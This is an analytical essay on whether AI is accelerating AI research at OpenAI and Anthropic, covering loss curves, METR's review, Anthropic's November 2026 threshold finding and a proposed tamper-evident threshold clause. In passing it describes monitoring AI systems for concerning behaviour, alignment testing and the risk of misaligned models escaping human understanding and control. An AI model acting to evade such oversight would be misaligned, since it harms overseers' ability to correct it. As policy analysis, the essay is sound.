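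OpenAI measured all its models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the last model.

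In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record of 13 models, excluding its internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. With loss as the index in Anterola and colleagues' procedure, OpenAI would appear to have passed a fivefold test.

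Neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's shows a break in early 2026, when the loss trend changed. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note of 5 December on this discrepancy. METR now estimates the change in loss at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, so even the fivefold result is uncertain.

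The ratio is large partly because the earlier slope, by which the recent one is divided, was close to zero. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because the company's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training. Had the earlier slope been 0.05 a year, the same recent improvement would have been only about three times as fast.

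In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) thinks ordinary delays could account for the break. In this scenario, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once, using computing power that was already available. A company that makes no gains for two years and three years' worth in the next has kept to its long-run average, but its last year looks infinitely faster than the two before. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

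The measurement may also be at fault. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the record corrects for this. If a passage has 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, its total loss is 270. Dividing the same passage into 250 longer tokens raises the average to 1.08, even if the model predicts the passage equally well. Such a change would make the earlier years look flatter than they were. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects some kind of artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

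Loss also leaves out everything after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among downloadable reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch's index still rose about half as fast as the best scores overall (uncertainty range 35 to 75 per cent). Measuring by loss would thus have missed most of the acceleration of 2024, and in 2026 it suggests an acceleration that the capability indexes don't show.

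According to Techkoll, METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss, and the balance between the two kinds of improvement has varied among OpenAI's models.

Anthropic responded with its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a development limit on it. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though METR found the break in its curve less clear than the one in OpenAI's. The companies use different test data, so their figures are not directly comparable. Mowshowitz thinks the direction of each company's own curve is more useful at first.

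### Can anyone measure OpenAI's fivefold test?

One criticism of OpenAI's Critical level is that nobody could show whether the company had reached it. OpenAI gives an example of a "generational improvement" but no general definition. It names no measure for deciding when later progress is "equivalent" to progress in 2024. "Several months" could mean three or six, which at five times the normal pace would produce 15 or 30 months of progress.

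The criticism of the wording is fair, but the test can be fixed. Anterola and colleagues replace generations with points on an index, use a dated slope to define equivalent progress, and set the minimum at three months. With those definitions, the Mythos calculation gives a clear answer even though the scores are imprecise.

The choice of index can decide the result. Measured by loss, OpenAI's recent pace is between four and ten times the earlier one, so an evaluator could defend either verdict. Epoch's index shows no break in the trend. OpenAI's framework doesn't name an index, so the company could choose one after seeing the results.

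### Evidence from inside the companies

None of these indexes shows who did the research. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation and its effects, many of which rely on records companies already keep. The table lists five, with some reasons they might mislead.

| Measure | Possible sign of automation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Less coding, more instructing and checking AI | A change in company priorities |
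| Number of researchers | Fewer people needed | Funding, the job market or a new strategy |
| Where computing power goes | More for the company's own agents, relative to customers | Changes in customer demand |
| Capital share of research spending | A larger share for computing | Bigger training runs or dearer chips |
| Computing needed for a given score | A faster yearly fall | Better data or larger-scale training |

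The capital share is the fraction of research spending that goes to computing. If a company spends $600 million on computing and $400 million on staff and everything else, the share is 60 per cent. Spending another $600 million on a training run raises it to 75 per cent, although no agent has replaced anyone. If the price of computing halves instead, the share falls to 43 per cent, although the agents are doing just as much as before. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest also looking at how computing power is divided between training and running agents.

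Headcount can mislead in the opposite direction. People often become more valuable as AI takes over the work around them, so a company might hire more researchers until shortly before it could do without them.

Staff surveys are an easy and direct way to measure how much faster people work with AI. But Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may raise their standard for a meaningful improvement as they get used to the tools. Researchers may also fail to report gains on tasks they no longer consider part of their job. The baseline can therefore shift even when the survey questions stay the same, much as "programming" stopped including the work that compilers did. Asking how long a fixed list of 2024 tasks would take with and without AI would reduce this problem, though people's memories of working without AI will fade.

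Most of these measures record automation that has already happened, and Chan and colleagues caution that they may track acceleration poorly. If agents do 95 per cent of the work on every project at a company, but one of a few senior people must choose each project's direction, the company can progress only as fast as those people decide. If AI then learns to choose well, the automated share rises by only five percentage points, but research could speed up enormously.

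## The November 2026 finding that a threshold had been met

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met its AI research threshold. A day earlier, it had published the system card for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and written there that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. Zinner compared the two documents and concluded that both statements could be true, since the system card's concerns a single model and the prospectus's concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go.

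### Ruling the threshold out

Anthropic first had difficulty ruling out the older threshold, for automating entry-level research. In February it wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder, and noted that it had already said so in the system card for Opus 4.5, the model before Opus 4.6. Its February risk report still argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model.

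In May, METR (2026) published a review in which it agreed with this conclusion but not with the argument for it. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and questions that were too coarse, and its earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, the argument dealt with full automation and did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up AI research a great deal before automating all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6. It recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators.

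A leading indicator changes early. If agents let researchers finish twice as many experiments this month, the experiment count rises immediately, but benchmark scores reflect the change only after the company has trained a model using the results.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered its models as of 15 July. They included an internal model, Model 2, that seemed more powerful than Mythos and that the company did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but the model can still speed up research inside the company as much as a released one. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but did not slow its development in general.

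Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was making its work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It thought other factors had caused the 2025 speed-up, but that its models had since become a key reason the faster pace continued.

METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall factor might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

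Anthropic's public wording, "less than two", was accurate, and a company that thinks its estimate is probably too high can honestly say that. But 1.2 is also less than two, so readers of the public report could not tell whether the estimate was close to two. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Anthropic left out the remark about plausibly exceeding 2, which was the information the public most needed.

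### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic also showed METR its forecasts for a future model and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work.

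On 5 November, METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research, along with *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated the current pace. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The conclusion applies to tasks with clear instructions. Progress may be slower on the parts of research that consist of deciding what to do.

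The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If 1.9 is the median and the uncertainty above it roughly follows a bell curve, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 40 per cent. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, so the choice of method adds as much uncertainty as the noise in the data.

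Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models refute the argument that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Mythos, and then returned to the old pace. Someone who looked only at public models could still make that argument. The unreleased models may not be far ahead, however. dprkay noticed that two of them share dates with public models and score only 1.6 or 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

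When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The ratio would also fall if, as in nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, because the industry's earlier trend would already have been steep and Anthropic's acceleration would add less to it. nostalgebraist stresses that each company sped up once, so the best models are not improving at four times the original rate.

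### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the increase in late 2025. AI's share matters because one of the two baselines in Anthropic's rate test is the pace the company would expect without a significant contribution from AI. In the table, the pace between March 2024 and October 2025 is 1.

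| Pace now | AI's share of the increase | Pace without AI | Pace now, divided by pace without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.18 | 1.61 |
| 1.9 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| 2.67 | 80% | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 3.0 | 80% | 1.40 | 2.14 |

In the first row, the pace has risen by 0.9, from 1 to 1.9. Other factors account for a fifth of that rise, or 0.18, so the pace without AI would be 1.18, and AI has multiplied it by 1.61. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the rise, the pace has to reach 2.67 before AI has doubled it. METR's central figures are therefore too low to meet Anthropic's test, but its upper figure of 3 is high enough.

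This arithmetic treats a guess as a measurement and assumes that AI contributed nothing significant before October 2025. If agents were already helping then, the pace without AI would be lower than the table shows and the ratio higher. Even so, the arithmetic gives one reason Anthropic might have thought it had not yet observed a doubling.

### What METR could publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's reports. METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and to tell readers whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster.

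| Subject | What the public could read | What METR also saw |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scores | A graph that includes unreleased models | Detailed benchmark and training data |
| Cause of the acceleration | METR's guess of about 80 per cent for AI | The evidence behind the guess |
| Obstacles to further acceleration | METR's conclusion that it saw none strong enough to prevent it | The analysis of possible obstacles |
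| Future models | No figures | Forecasts for a future model |

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If a company has found a better way to train models, publishing it could speed up its competitors, which is what the threshold is meant to warn of. A rough statement of how much faster Anthropic expects to become seems less likely to help competitors, though METR noted that some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing something sensitive.

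Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that the full case for acceleration was stronger than the part it could publish. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Even if the redacted evidence is the most informative available, it may not settle the question.

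### Low risk, and perhaps over the threshold

In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called an early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because the risk depends on what the models could do in July and how well Anthropic controlled them, while the rate test depends on how quickly models were improving. If the pace of improvement doubles, a company has half as long to prepare for dangerous models, even though its current ones are no more dangerous than before. To give warning, the threshold has to take effect before the risk is high.

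METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July, partly because the company had said much the same in its private report and because the indicator that came to 1.97 was almost at the limit. But Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

How much this matters depends on the burden of proof. The rule Anthropic adopted in October 2024 required it to show that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Nobody could have shown that for the July models, because the company thought a crossing was plausible. If the question is only whether Anthropic has probably doubled its pace, a factor just below 2 means the answer is no.

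### The prospectus and the system card

Anthropic filed its original prospectus on 26 October and amended it twice, and Zinner compared the three versions. In the first, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened to it before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that it had met the threshold. The company based the finding on its expectations for future models and on "our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models.

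METR's reports appeared between the two amendments. They may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic didn't cite them as its reason, and it had been considering the question since at least August.

In the system card of 9 November, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers. The model therefore fairly clearly failed the substitution test. Anthropic called its wider judgment that the model had not met the threshold "uncertain".

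Some invented numbers make it easier to see how the two documents fit together. Suppose a company's models used to gain 15 points a year on some index. They have since gained 28 a year, up to and including the newest model, and the company forecasts that the models it is developing will gain 32.

| Basis | Points a year | Ratio to the old pace | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models the company has measured | 28 | 1.87 | No |
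| Models the company expects | 32 | 2.13 | Yes |

The company could truthfully report that its newest model had not brought about a doubling and that it expected one.

### Does "observe or expect" allow this?

Under Anthropic's policy, the company meets the rate test if it will "observe or expect" a doubled pace. The word "expect" would be pointless if only an observed doubling counted. Counting expectations also suits the threshold's purpose, because Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. A company that waited for benchmark scores would learn about an acceleration only after the research behind it was done. The policy therefore supports a finding that doesn't depend on any particular model.

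The policy does not specify how soon the doubling must come or how confident the company must be that it will. If it were enough to expect AI to double the pace of research ten years from now, many people at AI companies could have declared the threshold met years ago. Anthropic can't have intended this, so there must be some unstated limit. Zinner observes that the filing doesn't name the future models, specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or give a date.

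"Expect" can also have a narrower meaning. A company might know that its experiments are going twice as fast while it waits for the model that will result from them. It would then be inferring its present pace from incomplete evidence rather than predicting a future one. Anthropic's phrase "our overall rate of progress" fits this narrower meaning, and "future models" fits the broader one. The difference affects how urgent the matter is, because only the narrower meaning implies that Anthropic's research has already doubled in speed.

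### Had Anthropic already crossed it?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputed Anthropic's decision about the model on Autonomy Threat Model 2, the company's category for automated research, under a heading that accused it of gaslighting its readers. Only days earlier, METR had estimated that research at Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. Mowshowitz accepted the company's decisions on biological weapons and, tentatively, on misalignment. He also complained that for every category of risk the company gathers data and then decides by "vibes", although he thinks the decisions are usually good.

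METR's estimate doesn't settle the question about Mythos 5.2. It describes the pace of the whole company, and much of the research behind that pace took place before Mythos 5.2 existed. Its central figure was also just below 2, even before subtracting the effect of other causes. Mowshowitz's complaint is stronger if it is about the impression the card would give its readers. They learned that the newest model had not met the threshold and that Anthropic planned to publish more about acceleration soon, but not that the company was about to declare the threshold met, which it did the next day.

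In that declaration, Anthropic concedes part of what Mowshowitz wanted, though it did not present the declaration as a reply to anyone. His post appeared on 11 November, a day after the filing. The remaining disagreement is whether Anthropic should attribute crossing the threshold to its current models.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) had concluded on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. She summarised the rate test as a comparison with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, with the added condition that AI must plausibly be the cause. METR's rounded estimate of "about twice" is enough to meet that test, but it would not be enough against the pace expected without AI, if the 80 per cent figure is right.

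Cotra also worked out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithmic research has to go two to three times as fast. In the simple model she uses for that research, where labour and computing power matter equally, output is proportional to

√(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, AI would have to make researchers four times as productive to double the output, and nine times as productive to triple it. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easier discoveries faster. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power in this formula, the figures would be about three and five before that adjustment.

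Anthropic's staff say informally that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold. This is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate, but METR found in May that such self-reports are poor evidence. The calculation is more useful as a check on the claim about causes. If AI were making researchers only 50 per cent more productive, it could hardly account for most of a doubling, and an explanation such as nostalgebraist's would be much more plausible.

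The rate test also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent this. Cotra argues that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. But she treats that extrapolation as naive, and her own model gives a reason for caution, because the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the pace at double. Relying on the extrapolation would take much more evidence than a single year's trend.

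### What Anthropic now has to do

The finding does not oblige Anthropic to stop developing or selling its models. As Zinner describes the policy, it brings into play a set of plans:

- Anthropic aims for a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it records critical AI development activity and uses AI to look for security threats and concerning behaviour by people or AI systems inside the company.
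- It plans ambitious security research, and systematic checks of whether its models are aligned. These would combine adversarial testing with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.
- It wants its own testers to become better at getting around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses.
- It will describe its progress and findings in risk reports, which are subject to external review.

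The more demanding measures that the policy lists for the whole industry are still only recommendations.

Anthropic told investors that it may lose sight of some of its own processes until no person or group can understand and control them, and the plans do address this danger. Recording everything is a sensible start. But if agents produce more work than people can follow, the record will be just as hard to follow, and Anthropic would depend on other AI systems to find out what it contains.

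Anthropic has promised to delay development when it is clearly ahead of its competitors, but only if it has a "highly capable" model. It based its finding on expected models and its overall pace, so it could declare the threshold met without identifying any such model.

In the same amendment, Anthropic deleted its statement that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold. It most likely did so because the statement would have confused investors alongside the new finding. But the system card covers Mythos 5.2 and not the company's other unreleased models, so the deletion removed the only general assurance about Anthropic's current models.

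Anthropic may do more than the policy requires. It clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate. On 10 November it told investors that it was still assessing the data and the implications of the finding, and that further reports would follow.

### What was disclosed, and to whom

Between August and November, Anthropic changed how it applied its threshold but not the threshold itself. The July text remained in force, and the rate test had included the word "expect" since April. In August the company compared the acceleration it could already detect with a factor of 2, and in November it relied on what it expected. This change would be suspicious if it had helped Anthropic avoid a duty, but it had the opposite effect. The reason for it, that benchmark scores arrive late, would apply regardless of the finding.

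Anthropic was still not a disinterested judge. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, which is a strong reason to declare a threshold met that it might otherwise have left undecided. Some investors may also find rapidly accelerating research attractive. As Brinsa notes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry in September to slow down, and the finding supports his position. These incentives happened to favour disclosure, but they came from the share sale rather than the safety policy.

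Where Anthropic published the finding is harder to defend. It used its policy page to announce its February finding that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the older threshold, but it put the November finding that it had met the newer, higher one in the second amendment to a prospectus. On 12 November Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was the August risk report. Anthropic had promised to record changes to the policy on that page, but a finding under the policy is not a change to it. The prospectus is public, but people who follow AI safety would not normally look there for such a finding.

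METR learned much more than the public did, and earlier. Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR that access, which METR called unprecedented, and Mowshowitz praised the August report for revealing alarming things the company didn't have to disclose. But a finding based on expectation depends on forecasts, which are among the material Anthropic withheld. Outsiders can roughly check an observed doubling against published scores, but they can't check an expected one until the models arrive. Mowshowitz has endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company.

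Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that AI developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could examine a forecast before anyone knew whether it was right, but if they worked on the terms METR accepted, they would need Anthropic's permission to publish it.

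## Writing a threshold whose changes cannot go unnoticed

Anthropic's rate test counted a doubling that the company only expected, but set no limit on how far in the future it could be or how sure the company had to be. A company can settle such questions when it writes a threshold, before anyone knows what result those choices will produce. If the threshold's meaning needs to change later, the company then has to edit the text, and outsiders can compare the two versions.

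### The parts of a threshold

A threshold can refer to a dated list of work instead of to "researchers" or "research engineers". For example, the list might contain 200 tasks that the company's staff did in 2026, with the role of the person who did each and the hours it took. If the company then stops hiring for work that agents do well, the list stays the same, so the threshold doesn't become harder to reach as the job shrinks. But some of the work will stop mattering over time, and the solutions may end up in the training data for the company's next model.

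A threshold such as "twice the rate of 2024 and 2025" needs an archived baseline, because a company could later get a different rate for those years by leaving out one model or retesting another. The archive can hold the scores, the questions, the testing conditions and the code that fits the trend. A company that doesn't want to publish all this can publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the files that comes out differently if anyone alters them. The hash can't show that the files were right to begin with, and a mistake in the archive will distort every later judgment.

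A threshold level is of little use without a duration. Suppose normal progress is 15 points a year and the threshold is twice that. In three months, a company gains 3.75 points at the normal pace and 7.5 at the doubled pace, so a two-point measurement error is more than half of the difference. Over a year the difference grows to 15 points, and the same error hardly matters. Stating the duration in advance also stops a company from choosing a convenient period after seeing the results. But a long duration delays action, and a company that waits a year at double pace makes two years of normal progress before it acts.

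Nobody can measure AI's share of a speed-up exactly, so the clause needs a rule for doubtful cases. One option is to presume that AI is the cause unless the company shows otherwise. The company then can't avoid a finding just by naming another possible cause, such as a new training method. But the presumption will sometimes be wrong. A company that sped up by buying many chips might have to introduce safeguards against automated research that isn't happening, unless it can use its purchasing records to show that the chips were the cause.

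A cost limit settles in advance whether an expensive agent meets the threshold. Suppose a task takes $1,000 of staff time and an agent can do it for $8,000. Without a limit, the company can decide afterwards whether this counts. If the limit is five times the staff cost, the agent qualifies once its price falls to $5,000, even if it is no more capable than before. The limit must use staff costs from a stated date. Otherwise, if researchers' pay doubled, the limit would rise to $10,000 and the agent would qualify at $8,000. The limit's weakness is that a company in a hurry may pay $8,000 anyway, so an agent that costs too much to qualify can still speed up research.

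With a single threshold, a company must answer yes or no to a question that may stay in doubt for months. Earlier warning levels, with lighter duties, let the company act before the doubt is resolved. Companies can also write the next level before they have a model that might reach it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model policy that draws mainly on the EU Code of Practice, sets at least one tier of risk beyond the company's current models and estimates when the company will reach it. However, staff may get used to warnings, or the company may come to treat the lighter duties as enough.

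The clause also has to say who decides and by what date. In METR's example, the head of research or product is responsible for the risks, and a chief risk officer, who cannot also run research or product development, monitors how well the company manages them. Naming the office that decides stops the company from passing the question to a more agreeable group when the answer becomes expensive. With a deadline, it also can't leave the question open while its models improve. But one person is easier to pressure than a committee, and a deadline can produce a hasty "no".

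The last part of the clause is the duty, which is what the company must do once it reaches the threshold. If the clause specifies the duty in advance, the company can't replace a required halt with a plan after reaching the threshold. But a heavier duty gives the company more reason to find that it hasn't reached the threshold, and this incentive was one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause.

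### A specimen clause

The following clause is an illustration. The company is imaginary and the numbers are invented.

> *Illustration: AI research threshold, version 1.0, 1 January 2027*
>
> 1. **Tasks.** Schedule A lists 200 tasks that our research staff did in 2026, with the role of the person who did each and the hours it took. We meet the task test when AI systems can do work that accounts for at least half of those hours, after subtracting the time people need to direct and check it.
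> 2. **Cost.** Work counts only if the AI system does it for at most five times what it cost us in 2026, adjusted for inflation.
> 3. **Pace.** Schedule B contains the scores, questions, testing conditions and code behind our baseline of 15 index points a year, the average for 2024 and 2025. We meet the pace test when our best models, released or not, improve at 30 points a year or more for at least six months. If the questions become too easy to measure progress, we test the same models on the old and new questions and link the two scales.
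> 4. **Cause.** For the pace test, we presume that AI caused the increase in pace unless both we and our outside evaluator conclude that AI accounts for less than a quarter of it.
> 5. **Warnings.** We issue a warning if AI can do a quarter of the work in Schedule A, or if our pace reaches 22.5 points a year. We also issue one if we or the evaluator see at least an even chance of meeting either test within six months, or think it plausible that our pace is double what it would be without AI. We then measure every month and begin building the safeguards in Schedule C.
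> 6. **Decision.** The chief risk officer decides whether we have met the threshold within 30 days of the end of each quarter and publishes the decision, with reasons, on our policy page. If the officer misses the deadline, we treat the threshold as met. The officer may declare it met on other evidence, but may not declare it unmet when we meet either test.
> 7. **Duty.** Once we have met the threshold, we will not start a training run larger than our largest so far until the evaluator confirms that the safeguards in Schedule C work.

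Another company could reasonably choose different numbers. Writing them down makes a change detectable, because somebody would have to edit "half" or "30 points" to alter the verdict.

### Three cases

Suppose first that the benchmark becomes too easy. By 2028 the company's best models answer nearly all the questions in Schedule B. Three models, released six months apart, scored 150, 160 and 170. A fourth, released six months later, scores only 176, because there are few questions left for it to improve on. The company has meanwhile assembled a harder set, on which the four models score 80, 88, 96 and 110.

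From one model to the next, the first three models gained 10 points on the old scale and 8 on the new one, so a point on the new scale equals 1.25 points on the old. The fourth model gained 14 points on the new scale, which equals 17.5 on the old, or 35 a year.

| How the company measures the fourth model | Points a year | Baseline | Ratio | Pace test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the old questions | 12 | 15 | 0.80 | Not met |
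| On the new questions, with a new baseline from the three earlier models | 28 | 16 | 1.75 | Not met |
| On the new questions, linked to the old scale | 35 | 15 | 2.33 | Met |

Only the last method follows the clause. A company could defend either of the others as common sense, but both would hide a doubling. The link between old and new points is rough because it is based on three models, but the conclusion holds as long as a new point is worth at least 1.07 old ones. The company has to start using the harder questions early, while its models still score differently on the old ones.

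Now suppose that by 2029 the jobs of the company's researchers have changed, and they spend most of their time supervising agents and the rest deciding what to study. Agents can do little of either, so the company is far from the threshold if the test is whether AI can replace "our researchers", but Schedule A gives a different result.

| Work in Schedule A | Hours in every 100 | Share that AI can now do | Hours |
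|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Running and monitoring experiments | 25 | 80% | 20 |
| Analysing results | 15 | 40% | 6 |
| Choosing what to study | 20 | 5% | 1 |

AI can do 63 of the 100 hours. People would need 10 hours to direct and check that work, which leaves 53, so the company meets the task test. The finding could still be a false alarm if research in 2029 no longer depends much on the tasks of 2026. The company could then draw up a 2029 list and publish the results for both, but it couldn't replace the 2026 list without saying so.

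The hardest case is the one behind Anthropic's July revision, in which progress stays steady only because AI offsets a slowdown. The company still gains 15 points a year, so it doesn't meet the pace test. It estimates that the pace would be 5 to 10 points without AI, which means AI has multiplied it by 1.5 to 3. A doubling is plausible, so the company issues a warning and starts building its safeguards. Suppose the safeguards take eighteen months to build, and the chip shortage that caused the slowdown ends after twelve. The pace then jumps to 30 points a year. Six months later, the company has met the pace test and the safeguards are ready.

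This case depends on an estimate that nobody can check directly. The company could avoid the warning by claiming that the pace without AI would be between 8 and 10 points, since AI would then have multiplied it by 1.9 at most. The clause therefore lets the evaluator's estimate trigger the warning too. A false alarm leads to some monthly measurements and an early start on the safeguards, so erring towards warning is easier to accept than erring towards halting.

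### Rules for changing the clause

Any of these cases might give the company a good reason to revise the clause, so it also needs rules for doing that.

A company that changes a threshold should publish the old and new texts together, mark the differences and give the reason for each. A summary isn't enough, since neither of Anthropic's accounts of its April 2026 change mentioned the loss of the 2018–2024 baseline. Deletions are especially easy to miss, because someone who reads only the new text has no reason to look for what was removed. Anterola and colleagues noticed that Anthropic had described a possible threshold for cyberattacks in an earlier policy, while conceding that the exact level and safeguards weren't yet clear, and that version 3.0 dropped the category without settling either.

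For perhaps six months after the change, the company should judge its models under both wordings and publish both verdicts. If the verdict is "yes" under the old wording and "no" under the new one, everybody can see that the revision made the difference. During this period, the duty should apply if either verdict is "yes". This rule delays an honest correction by six months, which is a real drawback when the old wording was plainly mistaken.

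Comparing each version only with the one before can still miss a gradual change. If five revisions each raise the required pace by 10 per cent, a twofold test becomes a 3.2-fold one (2 × 1.1⁵ ≈ 3.22). The company should therefore also keep reporting whether the version 1.0 threshold has been met, at least for as long as anyone can still apply that version.

No change to the threshold should take effect while a determination is pending. Under the specimen clause, a determination could be pending from the first warning until the company publishes a decision at a time when no warning applies. A company that stayed close to its threshold for years could be unable to correct a mistake in all that time, so the rule needs exceptions. Changes that can only make the threshold easier to reach could take effect at once, and the evaluator could approve others if it published its reasons.

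The company shouldn't make the final decision on whether a change is substantive, since Anthropic gave two answers about its April revision. An outside body could settle the question by applying the old and new wordings to the same set of real and invented cases. If the verdict on any case differs between the two, the change is substantive. The April revision would have counted as substantive on the steady-progress case alone. This method detects only differences that affect the chosen cases, so the outside body should be free to add more cases.

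The rules also have to apply to changes in the rules themselves. Otherwise a company could delete the rule against changing the threshold during a determination, then change the threshold the next day.

### What the law and the White House accord require

California's Senate Bill 53 applies its framework duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the modified framework and a justification.

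The EU Code of Practice calls for more detail about each change. METR's example of a company policy based on the Code gives each version a number, a date and a log of how and why the text changed. Under this policy, the company sends the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming an update. It also reassesses the framework at least once a year, and sooner if, for instance, a serious incident suggests that the framework is no longer adequate.

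The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a two-page voluntary agreement with six AI companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the other three. The companies set dates for these in December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they are to hire the auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

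| | When a framework changes | Outside scrutiny | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | New text and justification within 30 days | Developers must describe the role of any third-party evaluators | Law |
| EU Code of Practice | Version number, date and log; copy to the AI Office within five business days | Evaluators get access to the most capable versions of a model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe | Companies choose whether to sign |
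| White House accord | Nothing reported | An external auditor assesses whether controls work | Voluntary |

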